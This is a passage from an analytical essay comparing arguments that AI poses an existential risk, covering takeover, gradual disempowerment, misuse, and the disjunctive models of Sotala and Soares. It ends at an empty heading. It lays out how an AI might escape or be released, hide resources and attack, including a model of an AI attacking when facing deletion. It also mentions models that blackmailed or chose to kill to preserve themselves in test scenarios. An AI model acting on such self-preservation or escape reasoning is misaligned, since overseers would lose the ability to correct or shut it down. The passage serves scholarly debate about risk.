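The milder ending raises the question of why owners would not stay in control, since people who own the companies that own the AI should be able to tell it what to do. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI would work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to oversee, and that some systems might effectively own themselves. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes two counterarguments to a closely related argument. The first is that people do not usually lose power by having software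 that far outperforms them, and the second is that AI systems would have to compete for human users. These points hold for a route planner, because its users notice when it sends them the wrong way and can switch to another, but they are less reassuring for a pension fund whose trustees cannot tell good advice from bad.

Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" for societies as well as for AI systems, which makes their argument look more like the takeover argument than it is. People could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, so the two arguments do not share a premise about misalignment. For the same reason, Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough.

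### Harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses about how a catastrophe would happen. The decisive hypothesis is that superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event, perhaps a modest one, causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

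Kasirzadeh borrows from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. A small disturbance can spread from part to part, grow as each reacts, and at some threshold push the whole system into a different state. When one power station fails, for example, others may become overloaded until the whole grid goes down. Her main scenario is set in 2040. AI-made fakes have ruined public debate, criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories design pathogens with AI, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. She thinks it is a mistake to separate these social harms from existential risk, as people usually do, because they could add up to an existential catastrophe.

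Kasirzadeh's argument resembles the one about gradual disempowerment, but someone could accept one without the other. In relative disempowerment, the economy thrives while people lose their say in it, whereas in her scenario the institutions become fragile and break. Someone could believe that AI will run society so smoothly that it never collapses, and for that reason expect people never to regain control. Her scenario also includes deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism. Her contrast therefore doesn't correspond to the division into three routes, because it concerns how quickly and in how many steps a catastrophe arrives, whoever causes it.

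She leaves others to work out where the critical thresholds lie. That is a considerable gap, because without those thresholds it is hard to tell a society close to collapse from one that will survive its many serious problems.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* and in Kasirzadeh's scenario, the public does little. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this makes both accounts unlikely to come true as written. He argues that they include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that slows a process down. For example, people who lost their jobs might elect a government that restricted the technology responsible.

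There is some historical precedent for his view. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters have gone on strike partly over AI. Jedlička adds that the workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and the Chinese government controls technology more tightly. Disempowerment might then be neither global nor permanent. He thinks that even the expectation of very powerful AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to change how AI develops, which he calls a "social singularity".

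Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They answered that companies with growing economic power would use it to influence policy and public opinion, and that countries and firms that held back would lose out to those that did not. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived.

The disagreement seems to be about timing. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers back, and people would lose that influence if machines could do their jobs. Resistance would therefore have to succeed while employers and governments still depended on people. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance, but he does not show that it would come early enough, and he acknowledges that a government might suppress it and emerge stronger.

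His criticism is also a fair test of whether the arguments are separate. He says it does not rule out a takeover attempt, which could happen whatever the public thought. Laws that reserved certain jobs for people would slow gradual disempowerment but do little about a misaligned system in a data centre. If public anger stopped companies from building more powerful AI, however, which he considers possible, it would help prevent both.

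### The premises of misuse

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes a compact argument from misuse under the name "catastrophic tools":

1. Some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if anybody developed them.
2. AI will greatly speed up the development of such technologies.
3. AI will greatly widen access to them.

The conclusion that developing AI poses an existential risk requires a further premise, that somebody would use the technology. One of the counterarguments in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is that developing a catastrophic technology may not make its use very likely. Several states have had nuclear weapons for decades, and none has used one in war since 1945. But those states can deter one another, and there are only a few of them. If thousands of people could make an equally deadly weapon, it would not help much that nearly all of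 them were decent or afraid of the consequences. The premise about access is therefore probably more important than the one about speed.

The other counterargument is that technology deadly enough to threaten extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI. The evidence for this is mixed. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study in which researchers used an AI system for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. The system was narrow, and nobody would say it had plans of its own. But it only produced designs, and someone would still have had to make the substances and spread them.

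*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes two 2024 studies that compared plans for a biological attack made using only the internet with plans made using the internet and a language model. Neither study found a significant difference in how workable the plans were. The paper also cites company reports from 2025 as evidence that newer models had become more useful for such work, though an attacker would still need laboratory skills and equipment.

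Swoboda and colleagues conclude that misuse differs from AI with misaligned goals both in its mechanism and in how capable the AI has to be. People who worry about misaligned goals usually assume AGI or superintelligence, but much less capable AI can be enough for those who worry about weapons.

One form of misuse does require AGI. A small group that controlled an obedient AGI could use it to dominate everyone else. Dung left misuse out of his five-premise argument for takeover, but he and Hellrigel-Holderbaum now treat it as a comparably serious danger. They point out that if you believe a misaligned AGI could disempower humanity, you should also believe that people who controlled an AGI could. So the argument about this kind of misuse shares the takeover argument's premise about capability.

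People who misuse an AGI have to be able to control it. To run a dictatorship, for example, they need an AI that is aligned well enough to follow a plan with many steps. An AI takeover requires a misaligned AI, so better alignment would make a takeover less likely and might make a dictatorship more likely.

### Which premises the arguments share

In the table below, the reasons to expect a takeover come mostly from *Artificial Intelligence*, by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini. They divide the argument into four questions: why AI systems would seek power, why they would get it, why that would be catastrophic, and why anybody would deploy such systems. The misuse column covers weapons but not dictators with an AGI.

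| Does the argument need this? | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Misuse | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that is better than people | Yes, at what brings power, unless large numbers make up for it | Yes, or at least cheaper, at nearly all work | No, a specialised tool might be enough | **By takeover and gradual disempowerment** |
| AI with goals of its own | Yes | No | No | No |
| Misaligned AI | Yes | No, but institutions stop serving people | No, the AI has to do what its users want | No |
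| A sudden jump in capability | In some versions | No | No | No |
| Competitive pressure | Usually, to explain why developers take the risk | Yes | No | **By takeover and gradual disempowerment** |
| A failed public response | Yes, nobody prevents the takeover or stops it in time | Yes, for years or decades | Yes, both safeguards and defences fail | **By all three, but the failures differ** |
| Where it ends | Extinction or lasting loss of control | Lasting loss of control, possibly extinction | Mass death, possibly extinction | In part |

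Some entries in the table are less clear-cut than they look. Swoboda and colleagues include an intelligence explosion among the steps of the takeover argument. Bales and colleagues treat it as a separate argument, which gives one reason to expect AI far more capable than any person. They also mention two ways AI could gain power without being much more capable than people. AI systems might become very numerous, or people might hand over power voluntarily because AI is useful, as when an army lets it control drones. If people had already handed over most of their power, there might be little left to seize, and a takeover would be hard to tell from the end of gradual disempowerment.

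A takeover does not require competition either. Bales and colleagues note that some developers may not take the danger seriously, and that a system may appear safe until people deploy it. An overconfident laboratory with no rivals could therefore cause a catastrophe. Without competition, though, it would be much harder to explain why nobody waited for better evidence.

The only premise that all three arguments need is that the public response fails. This is a weak link between them, because the same is true of any preventable disaster. The failures also have different causes. Engineers may not notice that a system is deceiving them, voters may lose their influence before they agree on what to do, or a laboratory may supply materials to someone who should never have had them. Better checks on orders for these materials would answer the argument about weapons but not the other two.

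The table also leaves out the background assumption that AI will keep improving. If progress stopped tomorrow, the cases for takeover and gradual disempowerment would both become much weaker. The case for misuse would weaken less, because it requires only AI that is somewhat more helpful to an attacker, which its supporters may think already exists.

### Different endings

The last row of the table matters because critics sometimes answer an argument for one ending as though it were an argument for another. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three endings in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* In extinction, no living humans remain. In irreversible collapse, some people survive but have permanently lost the ability to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and prosperous, but they have lost their influence over the future and any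 realistic way of regaining it. All three are existential catastrophes, but evidence for one does not establish the others.

A disaster that killed billions of people would not be extinction. People live in many different places, and some depend very little on modern infrastructure, so an argument for extinction has to explain why no group would survive and recover. Sienicki and Sienicki express this as a sum. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of a whole civilisation, E an existential outcome, and Q the probability that humanity avoids E once C has happened. Then

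P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance of an engineered pandemic on that scale and a 95 per cent chance that humanity recovers from one. The pandemic then adds only half a percentage point to the probability of an existential catastrophe. An advocate of the misuse argument who wants a larger number has to explain why humanity would fail to recover. Gradual disempowerment mostly belongs in the second term, because it may happen without any event that people would call a disaster at the time.

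An AI system that regards people as rivals, or wants the resources they live on, has a reason to kill anyone who survives its takeover, while a virus does not look for people who have fled to an island. This is perhaps the best reason to think that takeover is more likely than misuse to lead to extinction. It depends on the premise about goals, which the misuse argument doesn't include.

Gradual disempowerment has the opposite difficulty. It is easy to imagine people surviving, but it is hard to show that their loss of influence would be permanent. Showing that people have handed over most decisions is not enough, because people often delegate decisions and take them back when they are dissatisfied. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore require an explanation of how people would lose the means of taking them back. Kulveit and colleagues offer one, arguing that losing economic power makes it harder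 to use political power, and vice versa.

### Remedies that conflict

One reader of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* complained that a classification of dangers is worth having only if someone can use it, and had expected the paper to say at least briefly what to do about each one. Keeping the arguments separate is useful in practice because a measure that protects people from one danger can expose them to another.

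Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives the clearest example in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory. He describes a tension between controlling AI and distributing it. Suppose a government fears bioterrorism and lets only approved companies and agencies use the most capable models. Terrorists will find it harder to get help, but a small number of people will have a great advantage over everyone else, and the journalists and courts that should be watching them will have weaker tools. If the government lets everyone use the models, it spreads power more widely but also helps terrorists.

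Barak thinks neither extreme would go well. He is especially worried about power ending up with a few people, so he wants narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. The right balance may differ even between two kinds of misuse. In cybersecurity, he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because it can fix faulty software cheaply and look after the computers of a hospital that cannot afford security staff. He therefore thinks getting AI to defenders matters at least as much as keeping it from attackers. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he sees restrictions on what models will answer as a way to allow time for better defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

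Distributing AI widely would not obviously help with gradual disempowerment. It might prevent a few companies from becoming too powerful, but it would also let every firm replace its staff sooner.

Alignment research creates a similar conflict. Companies train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, often by having people compare pairs of answers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that making a model more helpful and honest also makes it more useful to somebody who wants to kill people. Training for harmlessness is supposed to prevent this, but users keep finding ways around it, and a small amount of further training can undo it. They note that the developers of constitutional AI, in which a model supplies much of the feedback, acknowledged that the method could make "pernicious systems" easier to train.

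Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open the possibility of avoiding both a takeover and a dictatorship. A system could in principle serve everybody's interests instead of its owner's, or be aligned enough not to seize power but not obedient enough to carry out a tyrant's plans. But an AI could also be obedient enough to carry out a single catastrophic act for someone and still be liable to take over later. They think the trade-off should be investigated for each technique, and that many current techniques plausibly make misuse more likely. More reliable AI could even hasten gradual disempowerment, because a firm that trusts its AI has one less reason to keep a person in charge.

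Some measures would help with most of the dangers. Barak puts technical safety research first, since people need AI they can trust to monitor other AI and to check how governments use it. The worldwide halt that MIRI wants would also address several dangers at once. But Barak warns that a pause might protect the companies already ahead, and that checking compliance could require intrusive powers that somebody might abuse. So even a general remedy for takeover could make it easier for a few people to gain control.

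### How many arguments the table leaves

People who think there is a single argument could point out that the arguments about takeover and gradual disempowerment share two substantial premises. Both require AI that can outdo people at a wide range of activities, and both usually rely on competition to explain why nobody holds back. A critic who showed that AI would level off well below human ability at most work would have answered most of either argument.

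But the table does not support a single argument for all three routes. Only the takeover argument depends on the claims that AI will have its own goals and that these will be the wrong ones, which are probably the most disputed claims in the debate. The weapons argument depends on neither of these claims, nor on the two that the other arguments share.

The number of arguments a critic has to answer therefore depends on what the critic doubts. Someone who thinks AI will never be good enough to replace most workers can answer the arguments about takeover and gradual disempowerment largely together, but has to answer the argument about weapons separately. Someone who accepts that AI will become that capable, but expects it to do what people tell it, has answered only the argument about takeover. They should still worry about gradual disempowerment, and perhaps worry more than before about who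 will give the AI its orders.

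## The view that several routes make the case stronger

Some people think the variety of routes makes the case stronger, much as a house with several unlocked windows is easier to burgle than a house with one. A critic who finds a flaw in one story has shown only that the catastrophe probably won't happen that way.

Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, developed this view in the book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018). In an earlier blog post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), he described critics who complain that the case relies on a series of events that all have to happen: the AI has to escape, become powerful enough to take over the world, and do so before anyone notices. When these critics find one premise they can reject, they set the whole analysis aside. Sotala's answer is to look for other ways of reaching the same outcome and see whether the case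 needed that premise.

Sotala gives two reasons for listing several routes to catastrophe in his summary, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*. People who concentrate on one scenario are more likely to miss the others. A single detailed scenario also invites the objection that it is too specific, and Sotala agrees with this objection because every added detail is one more thing that has to come true.

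Variety can also help in a more modest way, by adding reasons to expect a similar kind of catastrophe. The philosopher Adam Bales (2025) notes that Kasirzadeh's threat model and a related one use different framings and different evidence. He thinks this gives us a more robust case for taking a family of such threats seriously. Sotala, by contrast, is looking for further ways in which a catastrophe could happen.

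### Sotala's branches

Sotala divides the usual case into two claims. The capability claim is that AI may become able to seriously harm people, and the value claim is that it may act on values that conflict with humanity's. He lists ways the capability claim could come true and leaves the value claim to others.

| Question | Alternatives |
|---|---|
| How great an advantage does the AI have? | Decisive, or only major |
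| How capable must it be before it turns against people? | Anything from very low to very high |
| How does it become capable? | One AI grows suddenly; many AIs grow together; power shifts gradually; an AI becomes good at something especially dangerous |
| How does it become free to act? | It escapes; somebody releases it; it stays confined but people do what it recommends |
| How many AIs matter? | One, or several |

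The top row concerns Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", which means enough of an advantage to dominate the world completely. Sotala thinks a catastrophe requires less. An AI that destroyed most of humanity and itself in the same attack would cause a catastrophe without dominating the world. He therefore adds "major strategic advantage", which is enough to threaten a disaster that kills ten million people or more.

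A disaster of that size would not by itself be an existential catastrophe. Sotala suggests that it could lead to one by disrupting institutions and making coordination harder, so that a later AI project goes even more badly wrong. This is plausible, but it is an extra step. Lowering the threshold makes the first disaster easier to reach and leaves more to explain about how that disaster would lead to a permanent loss of humanity's future.

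It may seem that an AI with only a small chance of winning would wait until its chances improved. Sotala uses a simple model by Carl Shulman to show when it would not. Let P be the AI's own estimate of the probability that an attack would succeed, and let EU, or expected utility, measure how good the AI expects a result to be by the standard of its goals. A rational AI attacks if

P × EU(success) + (1 − P) × EU(failure) > EU(cooperation).

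If success is worth 100 to the AI, failure is worth nothing, and continuing to cooperate is worth 50, the AI will attack only if it thinks its chance of success is better than even. If its developers are about to delete it, cooperation may be worth only 5, and the AI will attack if it thinks its chance is above 5 per cent. A rival AI that might seize power first would also make cooperation worth less. The AI's goals matter too. An AI that cared about the happiness of people now alive would be much less willing to risk killing many of them.

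Sotala describes three ways for one AI to become powerful suddenly. In a hardware overhang, the world already has far more computing power than anyone can use well, so whoever finds the right algorithm can immediately run thousands or millions of copies of the AI. In a speed explosion, machines design faster machines, which need less time to design the next ones. The third is the intelligence explosion that Good described. Any of these could help start the others.

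However, no single AI has to pull ahead. AIs that think much faster than people might prefer to trade and share ideas with one another, and their economy could eventually outgrow the human one. Sotala cites a scenario in which a population of AIs goes from doing the work of 30,000 people to that of about 5 billion in a decade. Alternatively, firms and governments might hand over one task after another because machines do them more cheaply.

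Like Dung, Sotala thinks that an AI could be dangerous if it excelled in only a few fields, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people. This answers critics who say that superintelligence makes no sense because intelligence has no single scale. Sotala adds that enormous harm may not require superhuman ability. The Soviet Union could produce about 90 to 100 tonnes of modified smallpox virus a year. He thinks the values of the people in charge, rather than a lack of ability, explain why nobody has caused such a disaster.

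An AI also has to be able to act in the world. It might escape through a technical weakness or by persuading somebody to help, but its owners might also let it out. They may want to keep up with competitors, commit a crime, or respect what they regard as the AI's rights. They may wrongly believe that it is too weak to be dangerous or that it shares their values. Somebody about to die might release it as a last hope. An AI might also officially only advise a company, but if its advice had always been good, managers might not want to risk their jobs by ignoring it.

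### How the branches combine

Taking one alternative from each row of the table produces a scenario. In what Sotala calls the classic takeover, a single AI undergoes an intelligence explosion, escapes, gathers resources in secret and strikes when it is sure to win. In another scenario, several much weaker AIs attack early, each trying to act before the others, and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. In a third, Google follows the advice of a strategy AI that quietly sabotages everyone else's AI projects. Sotala thinks people must assess separately how plausible each scenario is and how to prevent it, and he does not claim that they are all equally likely.

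Sotala's case is disjunctive within each row and conjunctive between rows. Any one alternative in a row may be enough, but every row has to hold. An AI can do harm only if it is both capable and able to act, and the value claim also has to be true.

Listing many ways AI could become powerful protects the case only against objections to particular routes. If someone proved that a hardware overhang is impossible, the other routes would remain. But a proof that AI will have values compatible with ours would answer nearly all of the case, however the AI became powerful.

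Most of Sotala's alternatives are also versions of the takeover route. His gradual scenario looks like gradual disempowerment, but he worries that the AI running society "might not remain docile forever". Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, think people could lose everything to systems that stay docile. Sotala's terrorist scenario is closer to misuse, but the terrorists release an AI that then acts by itself. A reader who already believes the takeover argument should not count all of Sotala's entries as further dangers.

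Sotala's best general point, which Dung also makes, is that a larger number of AIs makes failure more likely, because defenders have to stop every attack. The point is weaker if early attacks are likely to fail in public, because each failed attack would give defenders a chance to prepare for the next.

### Soares's conditions for survival

Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, reaches a much more confident conclusion. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he complains that people keep misunderstanding him. They think he expects humanity to hit a small target called catastrophe, and they cannot see how he could be so sure of it. He believes that survival is the small target. He puts the probability of ruin above 90 per cent within our lifetimes, and explains it with what he calls a toy model, in which three groups of things have to go right:

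1. The world has to be in a state where AGI can make things better. Some plan must exist for using an early AGI to keep the world from being destroyed, and a leading organisation must know the plan, accept it and have time to carry it out. Governments must not get in the way.
2. Researchers have to solve alignment well enough for good people to use AGI safely. They must see every lethal problem coming in time to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
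3. The organisations that build AGI have to function well. Their staff must care about alignment in the right way, recognise warning signs, distinguish real solutions from false ones under great pressure, and keep the technology from leaking.

The conditions are hard to meet. For example, Soares thinks having enough time very likely requires either that one organisation is several years ahead of all the others, or that every organisation able to build AGI is cautious and avoids pressuring the rest.

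His figure covers only misalignment. He leaves out misuse because he thinks that if humanity met all these conditions, the people in charge would probably be reasonable enough to make the remaining dangers manageable. That reasoning applies only after somebody has built an aligned AGI. It does not cover the misuse of weaker systems before then, so his figure is not an estimate of the total risk from AI.

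### Why his list counts as disjunctive

Soares calls his case disjunctive, although a list of things that must all go right looks conjunctive. Both descriptions are correct, because survival requires every item on the list to go right and any single failure is enough for ruin.

Suppose a traveller will catch her flight only if she has her passport, the train is on time and the airport is open. She will miss it if she has forgotten her passport, or the train is late, or the airport is closed. In general, "not all of A, B and C" means the same as "not A, or not B, or not C":

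not (A and B and C) = (not A) or (not B) or (not C).

The left side is false only when A, B and C are all true. The same goes for the right side, since it is true whenever at least one of the three is false. This equivalence is one of De Morgan's laws. If Soares is right that survival requires all his conditions, then failing to meet any one of them is enough for ruin.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an Effective Altruism Forum reference entry, contrasts Soares with Carlsmith, who treats an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI as requiring several conditions to hold. By the same law, people survive in Carlsmith's model if any one of them fails. So we cannot use logic to choose between the models. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Soares called Carlsmith's report clear and well reasoned, but thought its 5 per cent estimate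 was much too low.

The equivalence also helps show how Soares differs from Sotala. Sotala asks what could cause a catastrophe, so each of his entries is part of a story in which one happens, while Soares asks what survival requires. For example, Soares writes that an organisation must be able to recognise a false solution to alignment, and leaves the reader to work out how lacking this ability would lead to everyone's death.

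The two lists therefore need different evidence. Sotala has to show that something could happen and would contribute to a disaster. Soares has to show that nobody can survive without a given condition, which is considerably harder because a single overlooked way of surviving would prove him wrong. Such an oversight would also mean that the danger is smaller than his list suggests, whereas if Sotala has missed a way for AI to become dangerous, the danger is greater than his table suggests.

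### What the alternatives are

Critics of disjunctive arguments for doom have asked what the alternatives are supposed to be. If any one failure is enough, each must make ruin very likely even when everything else goes well. Some of the failures on Soares's list don't seem to do that. If alignment turned out to be easy, for instance, a company with poor security and quarrelling staff might still build a safe AGI. A shortage of time would be fatal only if alignment was hard, developers went ahead anyway, and the resulting system could defeat everyone, so this item on the disjunctive list is itself a conjunctive argument.

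Soares partly concedes this, writing that sufficiently good technical solutions might make good teamwork or global coordination unnecessary, so his conditions "aren't totally disjunctive". I think this concession matters more than he suggests. If good alignment techniques can make up for poor coordination, survival doesn't require both, and evidence that governments will coordinate badly is not enough to predict ruin.

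He also allows that humanity might avoid the alignment problem altogether, perhaps by learning to copy human brains into computers before anyone builds AGI. The probability of survival is at least as high as the probability of avoiding the problem in some such way, however many conditions he lists. He is pessimistic about the alternatives he knows of, so he keeps his estimate of the risk above 90 per cent.

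People who share Soares's outlook reply that conjunctive models also have a hidden assumption, that all will be well unless a series of things goes wrong. They question why that should be the default when people are dealing with something much more capable than themselves. The reply is fair, but it shows only that both sides have to defend their starting point. An estimate above 90 per cent requires Soares's starting point to be correct.

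### The premise that is missing from the list

A commenter called titotal found a larger gap in the essay. Soares seemed to assume, without stating it as a premise, that the probability of an early rogue AI defeating humanity was close to 100 per cent. Titotal thought it was quite low. Titotal also objected that Soares treated the alignment problem and existential risk as the same thing, when an AI might do things its makers didn't want without killing everyone.

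Bensinger, who had helped edit the essay, answered the question about defeat. He thinks human intelligence is a low bar. The average person, for example, cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head in under a second. He argues that evolution never selected our ancestors for scientific ability, which appeared as a side effect, so engineers who aim for it directly should be able to do far better. He also pointed to Go, where about a year passed between the first time an AI beat a professional player and the last time a professional beat the best AI. After roughly 72 hours of playing against itself, the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed what people had learned about the game in 2,500 years.

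Bensinger also gave this claim a disjunctive form in the list of basic reasons for expecting ruin that MIRI published the following year. He argued that any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough to let AI that can do science and engineering quickly outperform people.

These are good reasons to expect AI to become better than people at much intellectual work, but they are weaker evidence that it would defeat humanity. A Go program knows the rules and can practice by playing millions of simulated games. An AI that wanted to overthrow everyone would have to act in a world it understood incompletely, against opponents who controlled its electricity supply. Bensinger said that Go was a strong hint, not a proof. His answer argues for the missing premise, but it also confirms that the case needs that argument. If people could reliably defeat the first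 rogue systems, failing to meet one of Soares's conditions would often lead to a damaging accident instead of ruin.

Another commenter, RAB, thought Soares had left out other ways for things to go well. For example, AGI might be further away than people at MIRI believed, or it might improve slowly enough for people to respond. Bensinger replied that the essay was mainly for readers who knew MIRI was pessimistic but didn't understand why Soares called the risk disjunctive. That explains why the essay doesn't defend every assumption, but a reader who doubts them still has no reason to accept the figure.

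### Competence as a shared cause

Soares anticipates the objection that his conditions are not independent. He has warned against the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an event look improbable by dividing it into many stages and multiplying a fairly low probability for each. He imagines a reader accusing him of making survival look improbable in the same way.

Soares accepts that his conditions are correlated. A society that can solve one of these problems is more likely to be able to solve the rest, so the chance of survival is greater than the product of the separate chances. Suppose each of three conditions has an even chance of being met. The chance of meeting all three is one in eight if they are unrelated, but one in two if they always succeed or fail together. Soares also admits that adding more problems to the list cannot push the probability of survival below the probability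 that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

This does not make him much more hopeful, because he thinks the common cause is incompetence. His main example is the American federal government's response to COVID, which he says included banning private tests and confiscating protective equipment that states had bought. He doubts that a frightening but survivable AI accident would make people act sensibly, because the pandemic was a similar warning and the response to it was poor.

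The response to one pandemic is fairly weak evidence for such a general claim. Different parts of a government can be good at different things, and officials who restrict exports of chip-making equipment might handle AI better than health agencies handled the virus. Soares could answer that his conditions also require competence from companies and researchers, and he thinks most of the field isn't seriously trying to solve the lethal problems. But he would need to show that the same weakness affects all these groups.

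The only thing he knows of that could overturn his whole argument is humanity rapidly becoming much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else, so critics know what to look for. He suspects that many people already assume this competence in whichever part of the problem they know least. Engineers can see that the technical work is in a bad state but imagine that policymakers have things in hand, and policymakers imagine the same about engineers.

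The list of conditions is long, but much of Soares's confidence comes from this single judgement about competence. Someone who thinks governments and companies will respond competently has a reason to be more hopeful about nearly every condition, without having to answer each one separately.

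## The view that the case changes to escape refutation

Suppose a critic answers the argument that AI will suddenly become superintelligent and seize control. Defenders of the case then reply that a sudden jump was never essential, or that people will lose their influence gradually instead. The critic may well suspect that no answer would have satisfied them.

People who suspect that the case changes to escape refutation often conflate three complaints. The first is that critics have no fixed target, because no text represents everyone who is worried. The second is that the claims are too vague for any observation to count against them. The third is that the arguments change while the conclusion stays the same, which would suggest that the conclusion never rested on the arguments. Each complaint can be fair when the others are not. People with no agreed text could each make precise claims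 and stand by them. Even a book that everybody accepted as the standard case could be too vague to test.

### The charge of untestability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company that hopes eventually to automate all valuable work in the economy. Their critics tell them that this will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they respond to Yudkowsky and Soares's book because there is no standard argument to answer. They call the theory in that book unfalsifiable, but they do not claim that having several routes to catastrophe makes the case untestable. Someone could agree with them about the book and still think that the argument about misuse is easy to test.

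The theory, as they summarise it, is that today's training methods will produce AI with preferences fatally unlike ours. Since this is a claim about existing methods, they expected evidence from existing systems. In the chapter that makes the main argument for misalignment, they found about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens watching the Earth, and more than 1,400 words about an invented company and its AI, Mink. They want predictions about weaker systems that people can check now, though they say it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. They call a theory that makes predictions only about superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable".

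In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour by existing systems, including a model that resorted to blackmail, models that chose, in an invented scenario, to kill a person to preserve themselves, and chatbots that drove users into delusion. They think these cases show that AI has alien drives that mostly, but not entirely, coincide with being helpful. Barnett and colleagues answer that all six kinds of behaviour are distinctly human, so the list fits human drives better than alien ones. They add that such behaviour is rare.

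This answer is hard to reconcile with the charge of untestability. If the list is evidence against alien drives, then the claim about alien drives is testable, and its critics think the evidence so far counts against it. A further claim, that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence of its goals, is harder to test. Yudkowsky and Soares make this claim because developers train a chatbot over and over until it talks in a friendly way. If we accept this claim, misbehaviour supports the theory but good behaviour hardly counts against it.

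Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, and arguably most possible goals involving shared cookies are not generous, but the suspicion is implausible without specific evidence of a plot. This is a good reply to anyone who infers bad intentions from kindness. But we trust the coworker partly because we know a lot about people and why they bake for one another. The two sides disagree about how much of that knowledge applies to AI, and the comparison relies on most of it applying.

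They also object to the book's analogy with evolution. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which contains very little information compared with the brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter in the network directly. They therefore think training is more like upbringing, and note that a child raised where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably agree. A reader replied that adjusting every parameter doesn't give developers fine control, because they do it through a simple rule that would easily fit into DNA. People could hardly have this argument if the theory were too vague to have consequences.

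The objection most relevant to testing is about the period before superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that developers can test their ideas only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and that those ideas must then work the first time on AI that could. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage, when people can observe and correct problems. If they are right, people will get evidence about the theory while they can still act on it.

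### What defenders reply

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a defender of the book writing as S.K. answers the essay passage by passage. S.K. thinks the book's argument fits into a few plain claims, such as that training gives an AI goals that at best correlate with what the training rewarded. S.K. calls Yudkowsky's love of metaphors an unfortunate quirk that makes his arguments less persuasive but no less true. S.K.'s summary supports this, since a critic can deny any claim in it.

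S.K. answers some of the evidence directly. Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. S.K. replies that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model would gain nothing by trying. S.K.'s example of a drive that isn't human comes from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit.

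S.K. then says that if AI did have human drives, aligning it might still be no easier than stopping Germans from embracing Nazism. This keeps the conclusion but drops a premise the book relies on. Some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum did the same when someone reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues there. One called alien preferences a red herring, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. This reader had discussed the book with friends, found flaws in it and worked out better versions of its argument, and wished the critics had done so too. Another participant replied that an argument without alien preferences is no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's, and that the two would probably reject it.

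Critics should answer the best version of an argument to find out whether its conclusion is true, but they have to answer what the authors wrote to find out whether a particular book's argument succeeds. Refuting the book's argument doesn't refute an improved version, but defenders should then admit that the book's version failed.

Another defender in that discussion argued that the case has to rest on logic, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and when researchers do produce it in an experiment, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, that is enough reason to worry that a more capable AI might do it. That may justify worry, but it doesn't support the near-certainty of extinction that the book's title expresses.

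Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of claiming, whenever new evidence seems to challenge their views, that their theory was always compatible with it. They say this could be because the two men reinterpret their past claims or because those claims were always vague, and that the result is the same. But the two faults need different evidence, and showing reinterpretation requires an old claim that ruled out what later happened. The essay says that Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict that chatbots as capable as today's would be easy to make friendly. That is a weakness, but the essay quotes no earlier text in which they predicted the opposite. S.K. responds that nobody knows a utility function that would be safe to give an AI, which doesn't address this accusation either.

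### How the arguments shifted

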